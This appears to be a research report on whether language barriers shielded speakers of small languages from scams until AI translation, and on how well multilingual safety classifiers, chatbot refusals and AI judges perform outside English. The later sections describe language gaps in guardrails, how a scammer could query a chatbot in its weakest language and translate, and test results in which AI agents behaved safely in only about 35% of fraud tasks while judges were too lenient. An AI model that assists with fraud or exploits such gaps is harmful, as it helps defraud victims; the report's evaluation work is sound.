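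Institutional strength is most closely linked to whether victims recover their money, because institutions are responsible for freezing and returning it. By GASA's 2025 figures, about 33% of African adults lost money and got none of it back, compared with 12% in Oceania. If African victims had recovered money as often as those in Oceania, the African figure would still have been 23%, so better recovery alone would not close the gap.

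## Did language barriers protect people, and has AI removed that protection?

A scammer who didn't speak the victim's language used to have to write badly, which warned the victim, or pay someone fluent, which might cost more than scams in a small country would bring in. One hypothesis, which could be called the lost-shield hypothesis, is that these obstacles protected speakers of small languages until AI translation removed them. The lasting-shield hypothesis is that AI still writes and speaks low-resource languages badly, so their speakers keep some protection while AI-enabled fraud first hits speakers of large, well-documented languages.

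Invented figures can illustrate where the two hypotheses differ. Suppose a scam call centre can take an average of $0.50 a year per speaker of a language, and fluent staff cost it $600,000 a year. The language needs at least 1.2 million speakers for the centre to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $50,000, 100,000 speakers are enough. If the speakers are poorer and the centre can take only $0.02 from each, the minimum falls from 30 million to 2.5 million. Under the lasting-shield hypothesis, costs have not fallen this far in low-resource languages. Wealth matters under either hypothesis, because a small, rich language community is worth targeting at a much higher cost than a poor one of the same size.

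The ideal test would track fraud in a small language in which AI improved at a known date while nothing else changed. In practice, banking rules, criminal tools and the number of scammers change too.

### Iceland before chatbots

Iceland comes closest to that test. About 400,000 people speak Icelandic, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that online fraud in the language took off that year, three years before ChatGPT was released. A typical victim was the treasurer of a football club, who received an urgent payment request late in the day that seemed to come from the club's manager.

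Google Translate added Icelandic in 2009, but for years its translations were often comically wrong. It once translated the word for "youth" as "Youtube". Experts thought translation apps became good enough only around 2018. In 2019 Landsbankinn, a large bank, saw about six times as many cases of online fraud as the year before. Police estimated that foreign scammers had taken $13 million in 12 months, or more than $30 per Icelandic speaker. A detective recognised the apps' typical mistakes in the emails, such as odd capital letters, which is direct evidence that the scammers used machine translation.

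But only months before the apps improved, the government had lifted its financial-crisis limits on sending money abroad. Until then, even a scammer with perfect Icelandic would have struggled to get large sums out of the country. The two changes came so close together that nobody can say how much of the sixfold rise each caused. Icelanders also had little experience of online fraud and unusually high trust in one another.

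Newer AI models write better Icelandic than the apps of 2018, but the evidence on losses since then is mixed. Arion Bank (2026) cites a central bank estimate that fraud in payment services came to around ISK 1 billion (about $7 million) in 2024, considerably more than in previous years. Yet Arion's own customers have lost less to online fraud every year since 2023, which the bank credits to fraud detection, education and fast responses by staff. More convincing scams don't necessarily cause larger losses if banks also get better at preventing fraud.

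Icelandic is also better supported than most languages of its size. A Google employee from Reykjavik pushed for the company to include it early, and dozens of students and staff at Reykjavik University helped collect voice samples. The Icelandic case therefore shows that having few speakers gives little protection once translation is good, but not whether speakers of languages that AI handles badly are still protected.

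### Estonia, where the scammers hired speakers

People in Estonia lost €29 million to scams in 2025, three times as much as the year before. In *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, the state cyber agency RIA attributes the increase to the collapse of the language barrier. Losses had previously ranged from €5 million to €10 million a year, according to BB.LV's *Consciously deceiving their own* (2026).

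RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* reports that foreign call centres had recruited Estonian speakers and that real people had made the scam calls so far. This weakens the calls' apparent support for the lost-shield hypothesis. RIA expects machines to start calling in the coming years. Criminals were already using AI for phishing emails, messages and websites.

A single scam often involves two or three fluent callers. The first might claim to be from the Health Insurance Fund or offer to replace an electricity meter, then ask the victim to confirm an appointment by entering a PIN in Smart-ID, the app Estonians use to log in and approve payments. The second poses as a bank employee, says the first caller was a fraudster, and tells the victim to enter more PINs to stop the theft. A third may pose as a police officer. One non-profit organisation that was expecting an electrician lost more than €120,000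 this way.

In earlier years, scammers calling people in Estonia usually spoke Russian. According to ERR News' *Scammers remain active, bring in more than €1.2 million in three months*, some opened with a few sentences of Estonian and then claimed that all the bank's Estonian-speaking staff were busy. Estonians who were uncomfortable speaking Russian could easily hang up, but the country's large Russian-speaking minority had no such protection.

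Estonia's banks give AI a larger role. In Baltic News' *Estonian Banking Association*, the association says that AI helped scammers overcome the language barrier, and that fraud, which previously did not affect native Estonian speakers, now affects everyone. But the association said this before the surge of 2025, when victims had lost almost €5 million in nine months. If AI had already removed the barrier by then, losses had not jumped as a result. They jumped when people fluent in the language started phoning. The association's *Prevention of fraud* also attributes the largest share of losses to scam calls, at close to €11.5 million, compared with €6.3 million for investment fraud.

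The police have warned of AI-made calls in Estonian that imitate people the victim knows, according to ERR News' *Phone scammers using Estonian numbers, building trust to target victims*. This contradicts RIA's account, unless such calls are too rare to affect the general pattern, and neither agency gives a count of them.

Latvia's experience also suggests that people rather than AI did most of the talking in scam calls. A fraud expert quoted in ERR News' *SEB* said that calls in perfectly fluent Latvian had been spreading since late 2022, when ChatGPT was just appearing and could not make phone calls. Losses to phone fraud in Latvia rose by 48% between 2024 and 2025, to €23.7 million, according to BB.LV's *Latvia's population is being swindled out of 2 million euros a month* (2026).

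The supply of scammers changed too. *The rise and fall of Ukraine's scam call center industry* (Sukhov, 2026) describes how Ukrainian call centres expanded after Russia's invasion in 2022, at first mainly to target Russians, and increasingly turned to victims elsewhere in Europe. *Ukraine shuts down 94 fraudulent call centers in nationwide crackdown* (SC Media, 2026) reports that Ukraine closed the centres in August 2026. In Lithuania, the damage from phone scams halved within three months, and a banker quoted in *Sukčiavimo aukų statistikoje* (Diena.lt, 2026) linked the fall to events in Ukraine. An automated operation could probably have moved to other computers and recovered faster than an office of trained callers.

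Losses in Estonia have stayed high but have not risen further. Police received 1,816 reports of phone and online fraud in the first half of 2026, with losses of €13.2 million, according to nra.lv's *Krāpnieki izkrāpj miljoniem eiro* (2026). That is a little under half the total for 2025.

### Finland and the rest of Europe

In a November weekly review, Finland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-FI, 2025) makes the more modest claim that fluent Finnish text is easier than ever to produce because criminals can use AI to polish translated messages. In April, NCSC-FI (2025) had still listed grammatical errors among the signs of a fraudulent website. Errors can still reveal a scam, since some scammers don't bother to polish their text, but correct Finnish no longer shows that a message is safe.

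The agency does not estimate how much AI has added to losses. Finns lost €62.9 million to fraudsters in 2024, and banks prevented another €44.3 million in losses. Without comparable figures for earlier years, these totals can't show whether losses rose as AI-written Finnish improved.

If a small number of speakers still protected people, one would expect Estonians and Icelanders to lose less per head than Finns. Dividing the reported losses by approximate populations gives a mixed picture. In 2024 Estonians did lose less per head than Finns, but Icelanders lost more, and in 2025 Estonia's losses per head rose well above Finland's 2024 level:

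| Country and year | Reported losses | Loss per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2024 | about €10 million | €7 |
| Estonia, 2025 | €29 million | €21 |
| Latvia, 2024 (phone fraud) | €16 million | €9 |
| Latvia, 2025 (phone fraud) | €23.7 million | €13 |
| Finland, 2024 | €62.9 million | €11 |
| Iceland, 2024 (payment services) | about €7 million | €17 |

The comparison is rough because countries count different kinds of fraud, and a few cases can noticeably change a small country's total. The Estonian machinery maker Hekotek, for example, lost over €1 million in one scam, more than 3% of the national total for 2025.

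A survey of 22,200 people in 15 European countries also gives little support to the idea that speakers of large languages suffer most. Daily Baltic's *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (2026) reports that about 68% of the proceeds of fraud came from Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. That is only slightly more than these countries' share of the combined population of the European Union, Britain, Norway and Switzerland, which is around 60%. Average losses were highest in Switzerland, Denmark and Belgium. Wealth explains that ranking better than language does, since only about six million people speak Danish.

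### Japan's flood of phishing

Japanese has well over 100 million speakers and a vast amount of digital text, but its difficulty for foreigners may have deterred scammers. In May 2025 the security company Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide, up from between 100 million and 200 million a month before 2025. It analysed 240 million for which it had sender data and found that 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers, according to The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025).

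The 81.4% figure is based on less than a third of the emails. It represents about 195 million messages, so Japanese speakers would have received a quarter of the total even if none of the other emails went to Japan. That is still a large share for a country with about 1.5% of the world's population, though it may partly reflect which organisations buy Proofpoint's products.

Proofpoint attributes the growth of phishing in Japanese to generative AI. Its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, said in The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* that such phishing had been rare because hackers didn't know the language or what would be culturally appropriate. Now they can ask a chatbot how a Japanese supplier would politely tell a school district about new billing details. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui used language models to produce realistic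 phishing emails in Japanese.

Proofpoint's own technical report, *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages*, gives a more complicated account. It describes a ready-made set of tools for creating fake login pages, which Chinese-speaking criminals probably used. The kit checks a visitor's location, browser and language settings, shows the fake page to the intended victims, and sends everyone else to the real website. Proofpoint linked 172 million messages to it in January 2025 alone. Proofpoint also notes that mass phishing aimed at Japan was not new, since it had described similar campaigns in 2020.

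The kit probably matters more than AI for this type of fraud. Most of the messages imitated Amazon, and a criminal can send the same account warning to millions of people. He needs good Japanese only once, so he could have paid a translator at almost no cost per message. AI saves much more when every message has to be different, as in Kalember's example of the school district or in weeks of chat with one victim.

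The timing also shows human organisation, as the number of emails fell sharply around the Lunar New Year, when many Chinese workers are on holiday. There was also a lot of money to steal. By 16 April 2025, 12 Japanese securities firms had reported fraudulent trades through hacked accounts, with sales of about $350 million and purchases of about $315 million. These figures are the values of the trades, not customers' losses, and Proofpoint could not confirm that the kit was responsible.

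Proofpoint sells protection against such emails. One of its executives told Computer Weekly that its business in Asia-Pacific and Japan was growing three times as fast as its global business, and he attributed this to the changing threat. Proofpoint's commercial interest is a reason to seek independent confirmation, but the surge is probably real. Japanese authorities also reported an increase in phishing aimed at financial companies.

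Even if AI caused the whole surge, the Japanese case couldn't show which of the two hypotheses is right, because both predict that AI would make fraud easier in a language with so much training text.

### What AI can write and speak

The hypotheses make different predictions for low-resource languages, where evidence about scams is scarce. Language models perform worse in these languages, but how much this hinders a scammer depends on how much he has to write.

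Suppose a model makes a mistake that a native speaker would find suspicious in one sentence out of 100. A three-sentence text about a blocked parcel would contain no such mistake 97% of the time. A romance scam in which the scammer writes 300 sentences would contain none only 5% of the time. The figures are invented, but by this reasoning the language barrier should fall first for short, standard messages and last for long conversations. A scammer can also explain his mistakes by posing as a foreigner, which is easy in a romance scam and hard when he claims to be the victim's bank.

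People in Nairobi often mix Swahili and English in text messages, and many Indians mix Hindi and English. A model's correct, formal sentences may still sound odd to them, which might protect them from a stranger who pretends to be a friend. This would help much less against a fake message from a bank or mobile money operator, because people expect real ones to be formal.

Many adults in poorer countries cannot read well, and others speak one language at home but learned to write in another. They may rely on calls and voice messages, which makes them hard to defraud with text alone. Voice cloning removes that obstacle. Someone who could never read a phishing email may still believe a fake recording of her son asking for money to pay a hospital.

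Recorded messages are easier to fake than live calls because the scammer can regenerate the audio until it sounds right before sending it. An automated call has to recognise what the victim says, compose a reply and speak it within a second or two, and a weakness in any step can spoil the conversation. People who send many voice messages also leave more recordings on other people's phones, which scammers could use to clone their voices.

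Speech generation now covers far more languages than call centres are likely to hire for. OmniVoice, Xiaomi's voice-cloning model, supports more than 600, but its developers tested it in only 102. Even clear speech may not be convincing, because a listener may notice a foreign accent or the wrong dialect, especially in a voice that is supposed to be a relative's. Still, anyone can download the model, so in many languages the lack of a usable voice tool no longer protects people.

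### When the scammer already speaks the language

A language barrier protects people only from scammers who don't speak their language. Migrants and linguistic minorities in rich countries often share a language with criminals abroad, and they may find a call in that language more persuasive than one in the majority language.

The FBI's *Criminals Impersonate US Health Insurance Providers and Chinese Law Enforcement* (2025) describes a scheme that begins with a call in Chinese that appears to come from a real health insurer's number. The caller asks about a claim for surgery, shows false invoices on a video call and demands payment. If the victim denies having had the surgery, the caller transfers them to a supposed Chinese police officer, who threatens extradition or prosecution and demands a large sum for bail. The fake officer may tell the victim to keep the video running for 24-hour surveillance,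 which makes it hard to ask anyone for advice.

The language scammers choose determines who their victims are. Most Americans would hang up on a call in Chinese, while those who stay on the line are likely to have ties to China and may fear its police. A bank clerk or neighbour who overhears the call probably won't understand it. Some recent migrants may also not know what foreign police can legally do in their new country. An earlier FBI warning, *Criminals Pose as Chinese Authorities to Target US-based Chinese Community*, explains that foreign officials with legitimate police business in the United States must coordinate with federal authorities.

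None of this requires AI, and the November 2025 warning doesn't mention it. The criminals can easily hire Chinese speakers. The FCC, the US communications regulator, describes similar calls in which scammers pose as American officials as well as Chinese police. AI could let other criminals copy the method in languages they don't speak, such as Vietnamese or Amharic. It could also put a convincing face and uniform on the video call.

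The same pattern explains why Russian speakers in Estonia were exposed to scams before their Estonian-speaking neighbours. Both groups lived under the same laws and could use the same banks, but scammers already spoke Russian.

Official warnings aren't always available in the languages scammers use with their victims. The Federal Trade Commission's English and Spanish alerts, for example, don't help a Vietnamese speaker who reads neither. The FBI published its November warning in Simplified Chinese, with the same advice as the English version. Official warnings can also appear in a small language if a state supports it. The European Banking Authority's *STAFRÆN FJÁRSVIK OG SVINDL Í HEIMI GERVIGREINDAR* (2026) is a leaflet in Icelandic about AI-enabled scams, including fake voices and videos of friends, relatives and bank staff. Some migrant languages have far more speakers than Icelandic,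 but there may be no institution with a duty to translate warnings into them.

### Which languages have lost their protection?

The evidence favours the view that language barriers protected people from written scams in the national languages of rich countries, and that AI has removed that protection. Icelandic is the best example, because investigators could see signs of machine translation in the emails. Finnish and Japanese probably fit the same pattern, although nobody has separated AI's effect on losses from that of other causes. Phone scammers overcame the language barrier in Estonian and Latvian mainly by hiring fluent speakers, though AI may soon do the same work more cheaply.

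Language barriers may still protect people from scams that rely on long conversations or live automated calls in languages with little digital text or speech. No case here confirms this, and a language can be hard for AI without keeping its speakers safe. Swahili is a low-resource language, yet Kenyans lose money to scams unusually often. Many Kenyans also use English, and local scammers need no translator. People are most likely to have kept some protection if AI handles their language badly, few criminals speak it, and few outsiders expect to make money from targeting them. For many of these people, poverty may deter foreign scammers more than language does, and that protection weakens as AI makes small thefts profitable.

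## How well do safety classifiers work outside English?

Filters that caught scams reliably in every language could replace some of the protection that language barriers used to give. Most safety classifiers work best in English, but the gap varies greatly between products, and a few recent ones do about equally well in several Asian languages. Almost all of this evidence concerns hate, violence and sexual content, and very few tests cover scams in more than one language.

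### How a classifier works

Developers build a safety classifier using thousands of texts that people, or increasingly other AI models, have labelled as harmful or acceptable. They take a base model already trained on text in many languages and train it further on these examples until its output mostly matches the labels.

*SEALGuard* (Shan and Yang, 2025) describes how a classifier for English and nine South-East Asian languages checks a message. The software adds the message to instructions that list types of unsafe content. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 152,000, and converts each token into a list of 3,584 numbers. In 28 layers of calculation, the model adjusts each token's numbers according to the tokens before it. It then gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After training, the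 most likely next word is "safe" or "unsafe", which the classifier gives as its verdict.

Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the system chooses a threshold above which it flags a message. The usual default is 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones.

The same classifier threshold can produce different error rates in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested a toxicity classifier on hate-speech test sets in eleven languages. Its typical score for harmless texts was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the subtler hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. It also wrongly flagged 42% of the harmless French texts and 58% of the Portuguese ones. These harmless texts deliberately resembled hate speech, so the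 false-alarm rates would be lower for ordinary messages.

### The cost of a lower catch rate

Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 messages are scams. All the figures in this example are invented. A classifier with a 90% catch rate misses 100 scams. If it also flags 1% of the 99,000 harmless messages, it produces 990 false alarms. In a second language its catch rate is only 55%, so it misses 450 scams. The operator could lower the threshold until the classifier catches 90% there too, but the false-alarm rate might then rise to 5%:

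| | First language | Second language, same threshold | Second language, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 55% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Scams missed | 100 | 450 | 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 990 | 990 | 4,950 |
| Share of flagged messages that are scams | 48% | 36% | 15% |

Because scams are rare, false alarms outnumber caught scams even in the first language. With the lower threshold in the second language, people would get more than five false alarms for every real scam, and many would probably start to ignore the warnings. A system that blocked messages instead of adding warnings would stop nearly 5,000 harmless ones. Speakers of the second language get worse service at either threshold. Only a classifier that is better at telling scams from ordinary messages in their language can reduce both kinds of error.

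### Why accuracy falls in other languages

Most languages have few labelled examples. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) covers 51 multilingual test collections on safety and other subjects, and 36% of the languages in them appear in only one.

Developers often fill gaps in non-English training data with translations. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) aimed to build a small classifier for 100 languages by training it on only 13. They grouped the 100 languages into eight clusters, based on how similarly a multilingual base model represents them, and chose one or two well-documented languages from each. What the classifier learns in one language should carry over to others in the same cluster. For training data, they machine-translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages.

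Bansal and Mishra's main tests covered the 13 training languages and 11 others, including Hausa, Pashto and Sinhala. The classifier outperformed other classifiers of similar size overall. But the test sets outside English were machine translations too, so the results measure how well it recognises translated English rather than what Hausa speakers write to one another. It may also perform worse in the 76 languages outside the main tests.

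Translation can distort the examples. When Canadian government testers prepared Cantonese prompts for an international exercise, the translation software often produced Mandarin, and a native speaker had to make extensive corrections. Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original, so a translated collection of American scams would probably include fake tax officials and gift cards, but not the Kenyan caller who says he has sent mobile money by mistake.

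The base model may also split words in poorly supported languages into many fragments. The Swahili word "nimekutumia" means "I have sent you", and can refer to sending money. A tokenizer with a vocabulary built mostly from English text might have no entry for the word and cut it into four or five pieces, each of which also occurs in unrelated words. The model then has to work out from those pieces a meaning that English would express in a few familiar tokens.

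Safety classifiers may also work poorly on code-switched messages, which mix languages. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports tests of probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal calculations rather than its written answer. On code-switched prompts, the probes' AUC was close to 0.5, which is about what chance would give. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Retraining the probes on multilingual data raised the AUC in 19 combinations of model and language and lowered it in 21. The correct answers came from another classifier rather than from people, so these results are weaker evidence about real harm. Search software also performs worse on mixed text. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), the average score of one English-centred model fell by roughly 10 to 15 points when the text mixed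 English with another language.

The script a message is written in can cause a classifier to flag harmless text or miss harmful text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut that classifiers can learn, in which non-Latin script alone raises a message's "unsafe" score. Many Hindi speakers write informally in Latin letters, so a word list in the Hindi script matches nothing in their messages.

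Slang can make classifiers miss harmful messages and flag harmless ones. Singaporeans who say they will "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) are usually expressing frustration, but most classifiers treat the phrase as a serious threat of self-harm, as Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Localization*.

Labels from native speakers help a great deal. For *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025), nine native speakers labeled 13,717 YouTube comments in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Small models trained on these comments identified abuse with up to 86% accuracy, seven points better than the leading general-purpose models of the time. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) contains 2,951 test prompts written directly in Albanian, which has about 7.5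 million speakers. The prompts average fewer than nine tokens, like the short questions people type into a chatbot, but they are all in Standard Albanian, so they don't test whether a classifier can handle dialect or local slang.

### Thirteen classifiers in Singapore

Chua and colleagues built RabakBench to test classifiers on the languages of Singapore. They started with 1,341 texts in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Some came from local web forums, and others came from AI models that searched for texts that existing classifiers got wrong. A person removed any texts from the AI models that were unnatural. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote, and their labels agreed substantially with those of human experts. Another model then translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples that language professionals had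 chosen or written.

The team reported F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that are really harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

It is high only when both are high. Seven of the 13 classifiers show the range:

| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 67% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
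| Perspective API | 38% | 50% | 24% | 1% |
| WildGuard 7B | 79% | 69% | 39% | 2% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 55% | 53% | 53% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 61% | 54% | 66% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82% | 87% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79% | 82% | 84% | 83% |

WildGuard scored an F1 of 79% in Singlish, which implies that it caught at least 65% of the harmful texts, but only 2% in Tamil, which implies that it caught about 1%. Testing it only in Singlish would not have revealed its failure in Tamil. The tested version of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail did so badly in Chinese and Tamil that it was effectively not filtering those languages. However, Qwen3Guard scored slightly lower in Singlish than in the other three languages, and LlamaGuard 4 did best in Tamil.

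A low F1 on RabakBench shows that a classifier misses a lot of harm, but a high F1 doesn't show that people could use it without getting many false alarms. About 77% of the benchmark's texts are harmful, so a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 87%, higher than any tested classifier's average. In an inbox where 1% of messages are scams, the same program would have an F1 of about 2%.

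Some of the difficulty in Tamil may also come from poor translations in the test. Native speakers rated a sample of the machine translations at 2.5 out of 5 in Tamil, compared with 3.8 in Chinese and 4.1 in Malay. Singlish slang often has no Tamil equivalent, so a classifier may have failed to flag some Tamil texts because the translation had lost the insult. But bad translation can't explain why Qwen3Guard scored 83% and WildGuard 2% on the same Tamil texts.

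Shan and Yang found a similar pattern with a larger collection of 266,444 prompts. LlamaGuard caught 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% across the multilingual set, while OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 60% to 29%. SEALGuard caught 97%. Its base model already handled South-East Asian languages but scored an F1 of only 26% before safety training and 98% afterwards, so understanding a language isn't enough to recognise harm in it. These results come from the team's own benchmark, and SEALGuard might do worse on messages from other sources.

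### When the better classifier is the more unequal one

Sabadin and colleagues measured missed harm and false alarms separately, on tests that native speakers had written or checked. The harmful texts were hateful statements without slurs, swear words or open insults. The harmless ones used similar words for other purposes, such as quoting hate in order to criticise it. Two of the five systems they tested were recent multilingual classifiers:

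| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmful texts missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless texts flagged | PolyGuard 7B: harmful texts missed | PolyGuard 7B: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 26% | 1% | 61% |
| Spanish | 9% | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| Polish | 19% | 31% | 3% | 64% |
| Mandarin | 24% | 23% | 6% | 61% |
| Arabic | 63% | 29% | 16% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77% | 20% | 40% | 57% |

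Both systems raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi because they flag less Hindi text of any kind, so the low rate doesn't show that they treat Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard raises more false alarms in Arabic than in any other language tested, and it also misses more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

Making the classifier larger barely helped in Arabic and Hindi. In the nine other languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. The texts were clear to native speakers, who labelled them with an average accuracy across harmful and harmless cases of 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

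All three authors have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. They argue that classifiers should sort messages by what they do rather than which words they contain, an approach the company uses. They didn't test the company's product, and they published their code and results.

### Why other tests find smaller gaps

The best-known evidence of language gaps in AI safety comes from tests of whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, not from tests of classifiers. Sabadin and colleagues describe two such studies from 2023. In one, a leading model's safeguards failed on fewer than 1% of unsafe requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. In the other, requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful answers as requests in high-resource languages.

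These gaps have since shrunk or reversed in many models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five companies in ten languages. Failure rates across all ten languages ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%, and 22 of the configurations did worst in English. These included every version of Grok, which failed on 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali. Very few of Grok's safe answers came from a failure to understand the question. GPT models still tended to do worst in Swahili or Javanese.

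*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. Government institutes from several countries jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. They used up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human reviewers judged an average of 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, by as much as 14 points for one model.

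The results of the joint exercise and RabakBench can both hold because a chatbot and a classifier are different products. A company may train its chatbot in dozens of languages and protect it with a classifier that works in only a few. Tests of the same classifier can also give different results. Chua and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", as a flag, while Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe". Counting "controversial" raises the catch rate but produces more false alarms. RabakBench also contains many open insults and explicit threats, which are easier to recognise than hate expressed without telltale words.

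Chance can also create gaps between languages. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The gap between the best and worst measured error rates averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 3.3 points with 800. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the overall gap in the joint exercise, but several of its categories had only 100 prompts, so the language rankings in those categories are unreliable.

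### What the tests say about fraud

Most of these tests barely cover scams. RabakBench has six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. The closest to fraud is the "illegal activities" level of misconduct, where no classifier had an F1 above 42% in any language, compared with 69% for the best result on insults. Mismatched definitions may explain part of this gap, since each company divides up crimes differently. The Albanian set has 11 categories, none of them for fraud. The joint exercise included money laundering and tax evasion under non-violent crime, but it tested whether a model would help with them, not whether it could spot a message meant to deceive someone.

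A classifier could do well on all of these tests and still miss scams that contain nothing hateful, violent or obscene, like the romance-scam conversations that none of the three classifiers in Gressel and colleagues' study flagged. Equal performance across languages would do little to protect people from this kind of fraud if the classifier caught none of it in any language.

Sabadin and colleagues' tests included hate speech without hateful words, which is a rough stand-in for scam messages because a classifier has to recognise the purpose of both rather than their vocabulary. If scams followed the same pattern, a classifier that worked well in English could miss most of them in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. But scams also have features that hate speech lacks, such as links, payment details and requests for codes, and these look much the same in every language. The gap between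 languages could be smaller for a fake bank notice than for a scam written as a friendly chat.

Researchers have begun to test phishing directly. Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, asked three general-purpose models to sort emails into safe and phishing, then repeated the test with translations into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. False alarms rose for all three:

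| Model | Safe emails flagged in English | Safe emails flagged in translation (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged about 4 of 170 safe emails in English and about 41 of 170 in each of the other languages. At those rates, an inbox with 99,000 harmless messages would have about 2,400 false alarms in English and nearly 24,000 in any of the other languages. Translation may have caused some of the increase by making ordinary emails sound awkward, since two of the study's three standard prompts told the models to treat bad grammar as a sign of phishing.

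The test had only nine phishing emails per language, too few to show whether the models missed more phishing in other languages. One extra miss would have lowered the catch rate by 11 percentage points. All three models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may make fewer mistakes.

Phone scams are harder to study because researchers need recordings. In *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026) published the first public collection of Turkish scam and ordinary calls with matching transcripts, which contains 100 conversations. They tested seven language models on the raw audio, on automatic transcripts and on transcripts corrected by a native speaker. The models consistently did better with transcripts than with audio, and the corrections made little difference. Automatic transcription may therefore be good enough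 for scam detection in Turkish, though not necessarily in languages where speech recognition is worse. Because the collection is small, a difference of a few points between two models represents only a few calls.

Another approach is to detect the cloned voice rather than the scam. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (2026) introduces a dataset for testing fake-speech detectors in 66 languages and notes that earlier datasets included few low-resource languages. Xiaomi's voice-cloning model supports more than 600 languages, about nine times as many. Even a perfect detector would not help against the many phone scams that human callers still carry out.

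No study in this report compares catch rates for the same types of scam across many languages, using messages written by native speakers. Sabadin and colleagues looked for scam tests that paired harmful messages with harmless look-alikes, and for tests that compared languages, but found neither. The small phishing test by Hasan and colleagues partly fills the gap in language comparisons.

### Does it matter more who gets a refusal or who gets a warning?

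Refusals protect people differently from detection, because a scammer can choose the language in which he asks a chatbot for help, then translate the result into the victim's language. If a chatbot refused 80% of fraudulent requests in Telugu but only 50% in English, Telugu speakers would gain little, because a scammer could ask in English and translate the answer into Telugu. The protection depends on the lowest refusal rate among the languages he can use, which is the same wherever his victims live. Weak refusals in any language are therefore a problem for everyone, but they don't explain why speakers of one language would suffer more than speakers of another.

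Victims can't choose the language of the scam messages they receive. A filter protects someone who receives a message in Telugu only if it works in Telugu. Uneven detection can therefore make fraud more successful in some languages than in others, even when every scammer has access to the same tools.

A second government exercise lets us check part of this argument, because it tested both AI agents (models that can use software tools to complete tasks) and the models judging their safety on the same tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents about 80 fraud tasks in each of nine languages, and a similar number on leaks of private information. Kenya contributed ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human reviewers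 checked their verdicts.

The agents behaved safely in only about 35% of the fraud tasks. Across all tasks, English had a small advantage, but it came from one of the two agents, and there was no consistent pattern across languages. A scammer would have gained little by switching languages, because the safeguards were weak in all of them.

Results for the judging models, which do a similar job to classifiers, varied more clearly by language. Across languages, one disagreed with the human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. When the judges disagreed with the reviewers, they were usually too lenient. Both labelled one task harmless even though the instruction was to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account.

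This is weak evidence that detection is less even across languages than refusal. The judges assessed long records of an agent's actions rather than messages to a victim, and one judge supports only English, according to its developer. Each agent also did each task only once per language. In the earlier joint exercise on chatbots, the judge model disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9% of cases, compared with less than about 5% in Swahili. Detection can therefore be worse in a high-resource language than in a low-resource one.

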